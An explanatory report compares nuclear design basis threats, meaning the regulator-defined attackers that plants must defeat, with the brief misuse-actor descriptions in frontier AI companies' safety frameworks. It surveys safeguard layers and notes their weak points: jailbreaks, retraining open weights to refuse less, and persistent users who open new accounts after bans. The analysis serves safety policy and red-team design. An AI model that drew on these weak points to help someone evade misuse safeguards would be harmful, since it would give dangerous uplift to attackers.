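# Attributes of a nuclear design basis threat missing from frontier AI misuse actor profiles

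## Design basis threats and safeguards against AI misuse

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. A government agency writes it, the facility's operator designs security against it, and mock attackers test the result. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable ones, must avoid giving dangerous help to people they don't know, and they also publish descriptions of those people. These descriptions mostly cover how much the person already knows about biology, chemistry or hacking, whereas a design basis threat also covers attributes such as the number of attackers, their weapons and help from insiders.

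### Designing against a described attacker

A design basis threat is the "attributes and characteristics of potential insider and/or external adversaries" who might attempt theft or sabotage, "against which a physical protection system is designed and evaluated". This standard definition comes from the glossary of *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 International Atomic Energy Agency guide for governments. An attribute is a single property of the adversary, such as the number of attackers. US regulations have contained design basis threats since 1979, and plants must defend against them "with high assurance", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

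In the process the IAEA describes, intelligence services, police and other agencies first assess who might plausibly attack. A government authority uses that assessment to develop the design basis threat, which the nuclear regulator gives to operators as the threat they must defeat. Each operator works with the regulator to identify specific attacks that such an adversary could carry out, then designs its own measures to defeat them and sets these out in a security plan. The facility can run once the regulator has evaluated and approved the plan.

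A regulator can instead keep the threat information to itself and give operators a list of compulsory measures. A full design basis threat requires more money and competence from both the regulator and the operators, but gives more assurance that the protection is enough. The IAEA advises governments to consider one for the most dangerous material and for sites where sabotage could have high radiological consequences.

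Under the IAEA's rules, officials should ignore existing defences when they judge whether an attacker is capable enough to include in the threat description. Otherwise an operator could later remove the fence that had kept that attacker off the list. The rules also call for an upper limit on capability, which the government chooses partly on grounds of cost. Above that limit, the main responsibility for stopping an attack passes from the operator to the state, so a power company does not have to be able to defeat an army.

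A defence can only be called strong relative to a specified attacker. Suppose a steel door delays an intruder with hand tools for ten minutes and an intruder with a cutting torch for two, while the guards take five minutes to arrive (the numbers are invented). The door holds long enough against hand tools but not against the torch, and inspecting it cannot show which intruder to expect. Similarly, six guards may be plenty for two intruders but far too few for twenty. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* accordingly explains the design basis threat as the maximum severity of attack that a plant's security force must be capable of repelling.

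Changing the threat description therefore costs money. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed a larger attacking force, and the industry fought the stronger requirements over their cost, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a longstanding critic of the regulator, so this is one side's account of a long dispute.

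The last step is to test the plant's security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes exercises in which a mock adversary force that meets NRC training standards stages a commando-style attack while the plant's guards try to keep it away from key equipment. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, and since late 2004 has visited every plant site once every three years. A security plan that looks adequate on paper can evidently still fail. By Lyman's count, the NRC had tested 57 plants by 1998, and 27 of them could not stop the mock attackers from achieving a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman puts today's failure rate at five to ten percent of plants a year.

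Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks at US plants and will instead observe while the plants run them. The agency will still review and approve the scenarios, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Lyman has worried since a similar industry proposal around 2001 that operators who test themselves have too many ways to bias the exercise in their favour.

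The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's broader June 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace many prescribed measures with performance criteria. If it is adopted, more will probably depend on the description of the attacker, since fewer measures will be compulsory for every kind of attacker.

### Frameworks, thresholds and uplift

The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who gets help attacking critical infrastructure.

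A developer framework is an AI company's published policy on severe risks of this kind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first frameworks were voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though the developer still chooses most of its contents. In the nuclear arrangement, by contrast, a regulator gives the operator a description of the attacker, and the operator must accept it.

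Nine of the twelve frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for safeguards. For example, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a model reaches the company's "High" level in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's policy is not to release such a model until the company is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that pairs thresholds with the company's planned protections. Developers test whether a model has crossed a threshold by scoring it on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability.

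Behind most thresholds sits the notion of uplift: how much the model raises someone's chance of causing harm above what they could manage without it. For a given actor,

uplift = P(harm, with the model) − P(harm, without the model).

"Without the model" needs a defined baseline, and developers choose different ones. Among the frameworks that METR collected, OpenAI's compares against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares against a world without generative AI.

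Although the definition is formally about software, uplift also depends on the actor. A veteran weapons scientist may gain little from a model because they already had a high chance of causing harm without it, while a person who cannot follow a laboratory protocol even with help may gain little because they would fail either way. A developer therefore has to specify the actor to say whether a model provides dangerous uplift, and the obvious attribute to specify is level of expertise.

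The AI actor profile (the description of the person assumed to be attempting misuse) serves a different purpose from the nuclear one. The novice in a capability threshold helps determine whether a model needs safeguards, while the attacker in a design basis threat determines how strong the safeguards must be. Developers also briefly describe whom their safeguards should stop, but in far less detail than the IAEA's model table, which has a row for each attribute.

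### What a malicious user runs into

The safeguards themselves come in layers, and a user who wants help with a weapon meets them in roughly this order.

Vetting and identity checks matter most where a company offers a less restricted version of a model, known as vetted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, whose filters refuse approved security workers less often but still block clearly malicious requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use them, with plans to admit thousands of individuals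 and hundreds of security teams.

**Trained refusals.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Explicit requests for a weapon are the easy case. For legitimate science that could be misused, such as virology, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level explanations that an expert can use, but to withhold the step-by-step detail that a novice would need. This safeguard is therefore designed around a fairly specific level of expertise. Attackers try to bypass refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer anyway.

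Input and output filters, usually called classifiers, are separate programs that scan what the user types and what the model writes, and can block either one. Developers can adjust how strict these filters are, but a stricter filter that catches more attackers also blocks more honest biologists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. To decide whether such a cut is safe, one would want a fairly definite idea of who might try to misuse the model.

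Account monitoring can cover a user's activity over a longer period than the single exchange a filter checks. When OpenAI's filters block an answer, automated systems review the case and pass it to human reviewers if necessary. This monitoring requires records, and by default Mythos customers must accept 30 days of data retention for safety purposes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

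OpenAI can suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. Notifying law enforcement is the only measure here that affects the attacker offline, since it may lead to their arrest or imprisonment, while a ban only takes away their account.

AI developers also run mock attacks, in which they ask red teams to break their safeguards and extract dangerous help from the protected model. OpenAI wants its red teamers to work as "a determined and well-resourced adversary might". Shah and colleagues note that failing to break your own system proves little if a real attacker would try much harder, so they give the red team compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a deliberately weakened filter. This is sensible, but how large the advantage should be depends on how much effort the real attacker would put in, which can't be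 inferred from a level of expertise. Shah and colleagues concede that while red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Open weights

Everything so far assumes a closed model, which runs on computers the developer controls and which users reach through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and run the model on their own machines. According to METR, safeguards on deployment work only as long as the developer securely holds the weights.

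Most layers of safeguards no longer apply once a user downloads a model's weights. The developer has no account to verify, watch or ban, and no conversation to show the police. Filters work only if the user installs them, which a malicious user won't do. Trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but the user can retrain the model to refuse less. A model that never acquired the dangerous knowledge, or has thoroughly lost it, would still be unable to provide it. According to Shah and colleagues, removing a capability after a model has acquired it has so far proved technically elusive and may damage too many legitimate uses. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open one, which is why frameworks treat the security of weights as a separate line of defence.

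Preventing misuse of closed models depends heavily on safeguards that an attacker can probe, wait out, or approach under another name. Two people might each have a biology degree and no weapons training. One works alone, has a free weekend, and gives up after the first ban. The other belongs to a group of eight with money for dozens of accounts, a year to spend, and a friend at a laboratory that has already passed a verification programme. A threshold that sorts people by training classifies both as novices, even though their differences in group size, money, time, persistence, and access could change what the safeguards have to withstand.

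## What a nuclear design basis threat says about the attacker

Three nuclear security documents describe attackers and are easy to confuse: the national threat assessment, the design basis threat and the operator's attack scenarios. Some attributes appear in all three, but others are missing from the later documents.

### From twenty attributes to an attack

The IAEA lists twenty attributes that officials should consider, at a minimum, for each adversary in the threat assessment, though it accepts that they may not have data on all of them. The attributes include the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, their planning skills, their sources of funding and whether local sympathisers would help them. Officials should also consider credible capabilities that no group has demonstrated yet. At this stage they describe the adversaries and what they can do, and they consider specific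 attacks later.

The IAEA's model design basis threat is a form with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed. Officials fill in each row with a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, such as low or high funding. Some rows apply to any attack, others only to physical attacks or only to cyber attacks.

To build scenarios, an operator works through every credible combination of these attributes, estimating the attacker's likely routes, how long each barrier would hold, and how likely the sensors are to detect the attacker. The table below shows each attribute at each of the three stages. The last column gives the part of a scenario the attribute mainly affects.

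| Attribute in the threat assessment | Model design basis threat | Attack scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | No row | No direct role |
| Intentions | Theft or sabotage, yes or no | Goal of the attack |
| Persistence | Cyber row only: long-term or repeated attacks | Events spread over time |
| Dedication | Willingness to kill; willingness to die | Which tactics are credible |
| Demonstrated capabilities | No row; evidence for other rows | No direct role |
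| Number of attackers | A number | Size of the outside force |
| Weapons | Types, from knives to automatic weapons | Fight with the guards |
| Explosives | Type and quantity | Time to get through barriers |
| Tools | Hand, power or on-site tools; software and hardware | Time to get through barriers |
| Transport | Pathway: air, road, rail, water or underground | Route |
| Modes of access | Pathway; network connections | Route |
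| Influence over operations or staff | No row; overlaps with insiders | Help from inside |
| Tactics | Stealth, force or both | Barrier times and chance of detection |
| Planning skills | Diversions, split groups, combined physical and cyber attacks | Simultaneous attacks |
| Practical skills | Skills such as cutting communications lines | Whether the attack is feasible |
| Computer skills | Cyber expertise | Disabling alarms and other systems |
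| Knowledge of the target | Part of planning skills and cyber expertise | Weak points and hiding places |
| Funding | Low or high | Tools and resources for the attack |
| Insiders | Active or passive, violent or not; their job or access | Number of insiders and extent of collusion |
| Support structures | No row | No direct role |
| Time available (not on the list) | No row | Barrier times compared with response time |

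Officials use motivation mainly to screen adversaries. They first ask whether a group could carry out an attack with unacceptable radiological consequences. If it could, they ask whether it has the motivation or intention to do so, and they may drop it if it has neither. The IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable group just because it seems uninterested. A capable group with unknown intentions can even be a reason to write a design basis threat for a less dangerous site.

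Once a group has passed this screen, the form no longer lists its motive, because a fence delays an attacker for the same time whether they want money or a revolution. The form still includes dedication, in the two rows on willingness to kill and willingness to die, because these affect what an attacker will try.

The model doesn't list the time available to an attacker as a separate attribute. The closest attribute is persistence, which it lists only among the cyber attributes. For a physical attack, the scenarios account for time as the minutes an attacker needs to get through each barrier. This makes sense for an armed assault, which can't last long because guards and police will respond. It works less well for an employee who carries out a little material every week. For such cases, a note to the form lets officials specify "protracted theft".

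### A worked example

Like the steel door, a whole site may hold against one set of tools and not another. Suppose guards need 8 minutes to reach a vault after a sensor detects an intruder. The barriers between the sensor and the vault hold for 12 minutes against hand tools and 5 minutes against power tools. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The guards arrive in time if

delay after detection > response time.

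They arrive with 4 minutes to spare against hand tools (12 − 8 = 4) but 3 minutes late against power tools (5 − 8 = −3).

The choice of tools on the form also determines which improvements are worth making. If the sensor detects 90% of intruders, replacing it with a perfect one would raise the guards' chance of arriving in time from 90% to 100% against hand tools, but would leave it at zero against power tools. Against power tools, the operator has to gain more than 3 minutes, for example by thickening the barriers or posting the guards closer.

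Other attributes of the attacker also affect this sum. If an intruder with hand tools evades the first sensor and cuts for 5 minutes before another detects the intrusion, only 7 minutes of delay remain and the guards arrive a minute late. If an insider unlocks a door that would have delayed the attack by 6 minutes, the guards arrive 2 minutes late. The number of attackers isn't part of the sum, but it strongly affects whether the guards win once they arrive.

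### Rules for choosing the attributes

Officials who write a design basis threat first screen the adversaries in the threat assessment. They sort the rest into types and collect the attributes of each. They then adjust these attributes for policy reasons, tailor them to particular sites, and settle the final text. They may call a type "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but an operator can't tell from such a label whether to expect power tools. The IAEA wants officials to define each type by its attributes.

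The attributes must also form a combination that a real adversary could have. Taking the most extreme value of each attribute may look safe, but it can produce an unrealistic adversary. In the example above, it would combine the power tools with the undetected approach, which would leave the guards even less than 5 minutes. But power tools are loud, and there may be no intruder who could use them for several minutes without being noticed. If so, an operator who designed against one would be wasting money.

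US officials have had to make similar judgements. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff set a maximum weight of equipment and explosives for each attacker. The staff considered how far attackers would rely on speed rather than carry more weight, and noted that a fairly small amount of explosives could do a lot of damage.

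Officials judge an adversary's capability without considering existing defences, so they would have to list power tools on the form even if thicker barriers already stopped those tools. They should also record why they excluded any adversary, and reconsider the exclusion if new information undermines that reason.

Officials may then adjust the assumed attacker for policy reasons. They may assume a stronger one to allow for poor data, for threats on which they have little or no intelligence, or for threats that will grow over time. For a new facility, they may plan for more than the current threat, since building in protection from the start can be cheaper than adding it later. They may also assume a weaker attacker after weighing costs and benefits, which for the IAEA include the facility's value to society, the harm a successful attack would do, and the cost of protecting other things that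 could cause similar harm, such as stocks of dangerous chemicals. The attacker in a finished design basis threat therefore reflects both an estimate of the actual threat and a decision about how much to spend on security.

### The current US rule

The public version of the US design basis threat is in section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. As of July 2026, it covers two threats: sabotage that could expose the public to radiation, and theft of nuclear material that could go into a weapon. Power reactors have to defend against sabotage, and the fuel plants that handle the most sensitive material have to defend against both. The rule gives the attackers nearly the same attributes in each case:

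- They may use violent assault, stealth or deception, including diversions.
- They may come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, as a mixture of groups and individuals, or as individuals through separate entry points.
- They are dedicated, well trained (including in military skills) and willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to identify the equipment or locations that matter for a successful attack.
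- They have knowledgeable help from inside, which may be passive, such as providing information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining in the violence, or both.
- They have suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and effective long-range accuracy.
- They carry other equipment by hand, including incapacitating agents and explosives, which they can use to get in or to destroy parts of the facility.
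- They may use land and water vehicles to transport people and equipment.

Besides this assault, the rule lists an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb on a boat, and a cyber attack. Either bomb may be coordinated with the assault. The entry for cyber attack is just the words "A cyber attack", whereas the IAEA's form has six rows on the subject.

The public rule omits several other attributes the IAEA lists, such as funding and persistence. The most obvious omission is the number of attackers. A number exists, but the regulator keeps it and details such as specific weapons in restricted documents for people with clearance and a need to know.

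The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that accompanied the revised rule, explains how the agency arrived at the number of attackers. Staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, and kept the few very large attacks in the data. They also looked at known attacks on protected facilities, which are rare, and at terrorists' own manuals on armed assault.

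Some members of the public wanted the number of attackers to be comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11. The agency answered that the US government's official terrorism report for 2001 had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, although the FBI had counted one act by four coordinated teams. The number therefore depends on what counts as a single attack. According to GAO, the staff had also considered a larger force than the one they proposed, but judged that a larger cell would be more likely to be discovered before it could act. This is another case of the credible-combination rule, since the added strength of a larger force in an assault has to be weighed against the greater difficulty of keeping it secret.

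### What the 2007 revision added

The regulator had already ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker in April 2003. The 2007 revision largely turned those orders into a general regulation, after Congress had given the agency twelve factors to consider. The notice sets the old wording beside the new, and the main differences are these:

| Attribute | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
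| Number | "Several persons" for sabotage, "a small group" for theft | No wording on size |
| Organisation | No mention of multiple groups for sabotage | Single group, multiple groups, individuals or a mixture |
| Dedication | Dedicated | Dedicated and willing to kill or be killed |
| Knowledge of the target | No separate wording | Enough to identify what to attack |
| Inside help | A knowledgeable individual | No stated limit on number |
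| Weapons | "Up to and including" automatic weapons | "Including" automatic weapons |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive land vehicle | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bomb | In a four-wheel-drive land vehicle | In any land vehicle or a boat, possibly alongside an assault |
| Cyber attack | No mention | Included |

Several of these edits remove a limit instead of adding a capability. Changing "up to and including" to "including" made an automatic weapon an example of what a plant had to expect, where it had been the maximum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped "several persons" and "small group" because it found the phrases too subjective, and argued that this made the assumed attacker more flexible. The edits also added wording about willingness to die, which the agency had assumed since the first design basis threats.

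Operators and critics read these descriptions closely. The draft rule, for example, described attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams". Commenters objected that "or" might let a plant prepare for a single team and ignore the possibility of three. The agency didn't accept that the phrase was ambiguous, but it rewrote the rule to require plants to handle each mode of attack, so a plan that works only against one large group or only against several small ones doesn't comply.

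### Where the operator's responsibility ends

The US limits the attacker's assumed capability to what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. According to the Congressional Research Service, the regulator in 2003 described its strengthened design basis threat as the "largest reasonable threat" for a regulated private guard force under existing law.

This test was most contested when applied to attacks by aircraft. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the draft rule asked for steel barriers or something similar around plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused and left aircraft out of the design basis threat. It reasoned that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons such as ground-based missiles, which raise questions about who may order them fired and what happens to people living nearby. It left active defence to the military and the aviation authorities,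 but required plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

An attack outside the design basis threat can still affect how a plant is built. The Congressional Research Service reports that since 2009, designers of new US reactors have had to show that if a large airliner hit the plant, either the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact. They must also show similar protection for spent fuel.

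A 1967 rule also exempts US plants from having to protect themselves against attacks by an "enemy of the United States". Officials wrote the rule because they were worried about a Cuban attack on reactors in Florida. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the rule is separate from the design basis threat, which concerns what attackers can do, not who sponsors them. An operator can therefore be responsible for defending against a terrorist group even if the government regards that group as an enemy.

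Several commenters asked for a clear boundary between the operator's job and the government's. The agency replied that setting one was "neither possible nor desirable", and that it preferred joint planning. If a force stronger than the one described attacks, the agency expects the plant's guards to keep fighting, though less and less effectively, while police and federal agencies bring in what they can. This is less clear-cut than the IAEA's upper limit, but probably closer to what would happen in a real attack.

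### Did cost shape the US attacker?

Critics have long suspected that the attacker described in the US design basis threat is as strong as the nuclear industry can afford to defend against. The best public evidence, GAO's review of the 2003 revision, supports this suspicion better for some of the attacker's attributes than for others.

GAO found the process generally logical and well defined. For each weapon or tactic, staff looked at which groups had used it, how often, and whether they had done so in a stable country or a civil war. They also considered how easily others could acquire it and whether the target had security comparable to a nuclear plant's. The final number of attackers matched the staff's recommendation, so GAO's findings don't show that anyone cut the number to suit the industry.

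The agency's staff considered a larger vehicle bomb but decided against it after hearing from outside parties, including the industry. They also dropped certain weapons from their draft after meetings in which the industry had urged their removal, arguing that they were too expensive to defend against or belonged to an enemy of the United States. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant.

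Agency officials told GAO that the staff had changed their recommendations after further work on the intelligence and on what defences were reasonable, not because the industry objected. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but it criticized the process for making the threat appear to be based on what the industry found feasible. It also complained that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably handle. Officials answered that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

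Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a stronger charge than GAO. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she told Congress that the report detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". The agency later changed its procedure. According to an update from GAO, the threat assessment branch now gives senior management its initial assessment before it can have any responsibility for collecting the industry's views, and a different branch evaluates those views first.

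Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, criticize the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense for setting different requirements, even for sites with equivalent nuclear material, when all three start from the same national intelligence estimates. They want one design basis threat for every site where an attack could be catastrophic. They concede that private operators might be unable to meet it for economic or legal reasons, but argue that the government should then supply the missing security instead of artificially reducing the assumed threat.

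The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rejected the charge about cost in its 2007 notice. The law bars it from considering economic factors when it decides what protection is adequate, and it said it had not considered them. It attributed the limits of the design basis threat to threat assessments, its own experience, and legal restrictions on the weapons private guards can carry. In its view, it would be unreasonable to describe an attacker whom guards could defeat only with weapons they are not allowed to have.

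This reply is reasonable, but it applies only to the public rule. The agency added that it may consider the relative costs of different ways of meeting the requirements when it settles implementation details in its restricted guidance. That guidance also contains the attributes outsiders most want to check, such as the number of attackers and their weapons. The IAEA openly allows cost to influence the threat description, so the stronger objection to the US process is that the public cannot see how much cost influenced the result.

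Even people with access to the classified details have disagreed about what capabilities the attacker should have. In January 2009 the agency's staff proposed adding to those in the classified documents. According to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the commissioners split 2–2 with one seat vacant, and the proposal failed.

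## How frontier AI frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model

AI developers have no standard form for describing an attacker. Their descriptions are a few words long, usually inside the definition of a capability threshold and sometimes in a footnote or appendix. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected every passage describing the people who might use a model for a cyberattack or for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The passages come from twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. Since then Anthropic has revised one of its descriptions and OpenAI has published a second framework.

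### Who would gain from the model

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* both date from April 2026. Google's replaced the September 2025 version that Zhang quotes and added a lower set of thresholds for less extreme risks. The table gives the main phrases from seven developers. Those from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from Zhang's extracts.

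| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)"; "a well-resourced team" | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | "novice" with "a basic relevant technical background"; "an expert" | "small organizations"; "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Google, September 2025 (since replaced) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
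| Meta, April 2026 | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors"; "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Only a yardstick: work that takes "human expert teams one month or more" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "medium-skilled actor"; expert with "PhD level education in related fields" | "low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor" with "undergraduate level understanding" |
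| xAI, December 2025 | No description | No description |

Most of the biological thresholds treat a model as dangerous when it can help people with limited scientific training, but developers draw the line in different places. The technology company G42 describes an "individual with only introductory biology experience". Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Amazon includes anyone who is not an expert in the subject, which could include a chemist with a doctorate who has never worked with viruses. A model that could help that chemist but not a first-year biology student might concern Amazon but not G42.

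Most frameworks that describe potential misusers also describe a more capable actor, who might use a model to create a new kind of weapon. OpenAI describes this actor only as "an expert". Anthropic's example was a "moderately resourced expert-backed" team until May 2026, when the company rewrote the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold now applies when a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

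Footnotes explain most of these terms. The team might be "a program with millions of dollars available" and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. The small number of specialists might be a few hundred, and "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic adds that it means teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors, which is close to the IAEA's rule that an attacker's attributes must form a credible combination. The description doesn't specify the team's size or how much time it has.

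Descriptions of cyber attackers are less detailed. The Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold in cybersecurity doesn't mention a person. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The newer framework uses nearly the same definition but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Its examples include "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns. A nuclear planner would recognise duration and stealth as attributes, but here they describe what the model can do, and the framework doesn't specify how patient or cautious the user is.

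At the "Critical" threshold, the user's expertise hardly matters. One way for a model to reach it is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, an unreleased model. If a user only has to state a goal, safeguard designers learn very little from knowing that the user is a novice. They would learn more from the user's budget, number of accounts, or willingness to try again after a ban.

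### Who the safeguards have to stop

Some frameworks have separate wording for the people whom safeguards must resist. Anthropic's is the most developed. For each threshold it recommends an argument that any frontier developer should be able to make, and each argument covers a different set of people:

- For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "individual users and relatively small teams" should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights.
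- For novel weapons, even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.
- For models that can automate AI research, the argument has to cover teams of users "backed by top-tier states", as well as malicious employees with the highest levels of access, up to and including the chief executive.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It expects to continuously meet the recommendation for known weapons, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

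The descriptions of actors matter more than they used to. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each capability level would require. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". This is closer to the nuclear arrangement, in which the attacker is defined in advance and the operator chooses the measures. But Anthropic's table defines the attacker loosely. A "relatively small" team could be three people or thirty, and thirty people might get past a filter that three couldn't get past in a month.

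Anthropic has been more concrete about its mock attackers. It offers bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find as many serious jailbreaks as the bounty programme's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says this could eventually help the company stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards". Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Whether a method matches the bounty participants can be checked, but the goal doesn't establish how those participants compare with a state's dedicated team, which is harder to determine.

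OpenAI describes malicious users by occupation, as "professional hackers" who automate their attacks and "terrorists" who consult a model while debugging a biological weapon. The tests it proposes for its safeguards cover attributes that the thresholds leave out, such as money and persistence. Red teams would report their "success per resources", including their success in creating a certain number of accounts without detection. Identity checks would have to stop a banned user from creating new accounts at scale.

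None of the OpenAI wording in Zhang's extracts gives the attacker a budget, so there is no figure to judge a red team's results against. Suppose a red team needs $50,000 worth of work (an invented number) to get past a filter. That is reassuring if the attacker has $5,000 and alarming if they have $500,000.

The same gap affects the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers need to draw out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could, a process they call elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a fixed rule, such as using 1% of compute on elicitation, in favor of matching the expected efforts of potential adversaries. Microsoft similarly wants to extrapolate to the resources "available to actors". Meta's policy is to consider an adversary's costs and access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Google warns that other actors may put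 much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. All four developers accept that an attacker's resources matter, but they mostly don't publish an estimate of them.

### What Zhang found

Four of the twelve developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) describe no actor in either field. Several others rely on grades such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Zhang asks what makes someone an expert, where low skill ends and medium skill begins, and what it means to be well-resourced. Anthropic's policy now defines "well-resourced", at least for novel weapons. Meta, Microsoft and Google also used the term, but none of the passages Zhang extracted from their policies defines it.

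Zhang's complaint is about more than tidiness. All of these companies want their tests to be realistic, but a test can only be realistic relative to somebody. One example is the choice between two common ways of scoring a model, pass@5 and pass@100, which count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 or in 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

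1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 5 attempts and 87% in 100. The same model therefore looks fairly safe when scored on 5 attempts and dangerous when scored on 100. Which score is right depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Describing the attacker as a "low-skilled actor" settles at most the second question.

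Two companies can also seem to measure the same risk while assuming different kinds of actors. If one company measures uplift in undergraduates and another in people with doctorates, their baselines differ, and so do their results. Zhang thinks developers can disagree about which actors to worry about, as long as they state their assumptions in comparable terms so that the disagreement is visible.

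Zhang also points out that most of the developers in the survey with detailed descriptions keep their best models closed, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no description of threat actors. Open-weight developers have the most reason to think about attackers before release, because they can't ban a user or tighten a filter afterward.

The AI company Magic's July 2024 policy, one of the oldest, is the clearest exception to the general vagueness. It describes a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million on computing power, and who then has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Because the policy specifies skill, time and money, a tester could work out roughly how many attempts $1 million buys and stop after that many. The combination may not be credible, since few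 people with undergraduate skills have $1 million to spend on an attack. Magic's actor might need the backing of a sponsor or a criminal group, and the group would probably have other useful attributes too.

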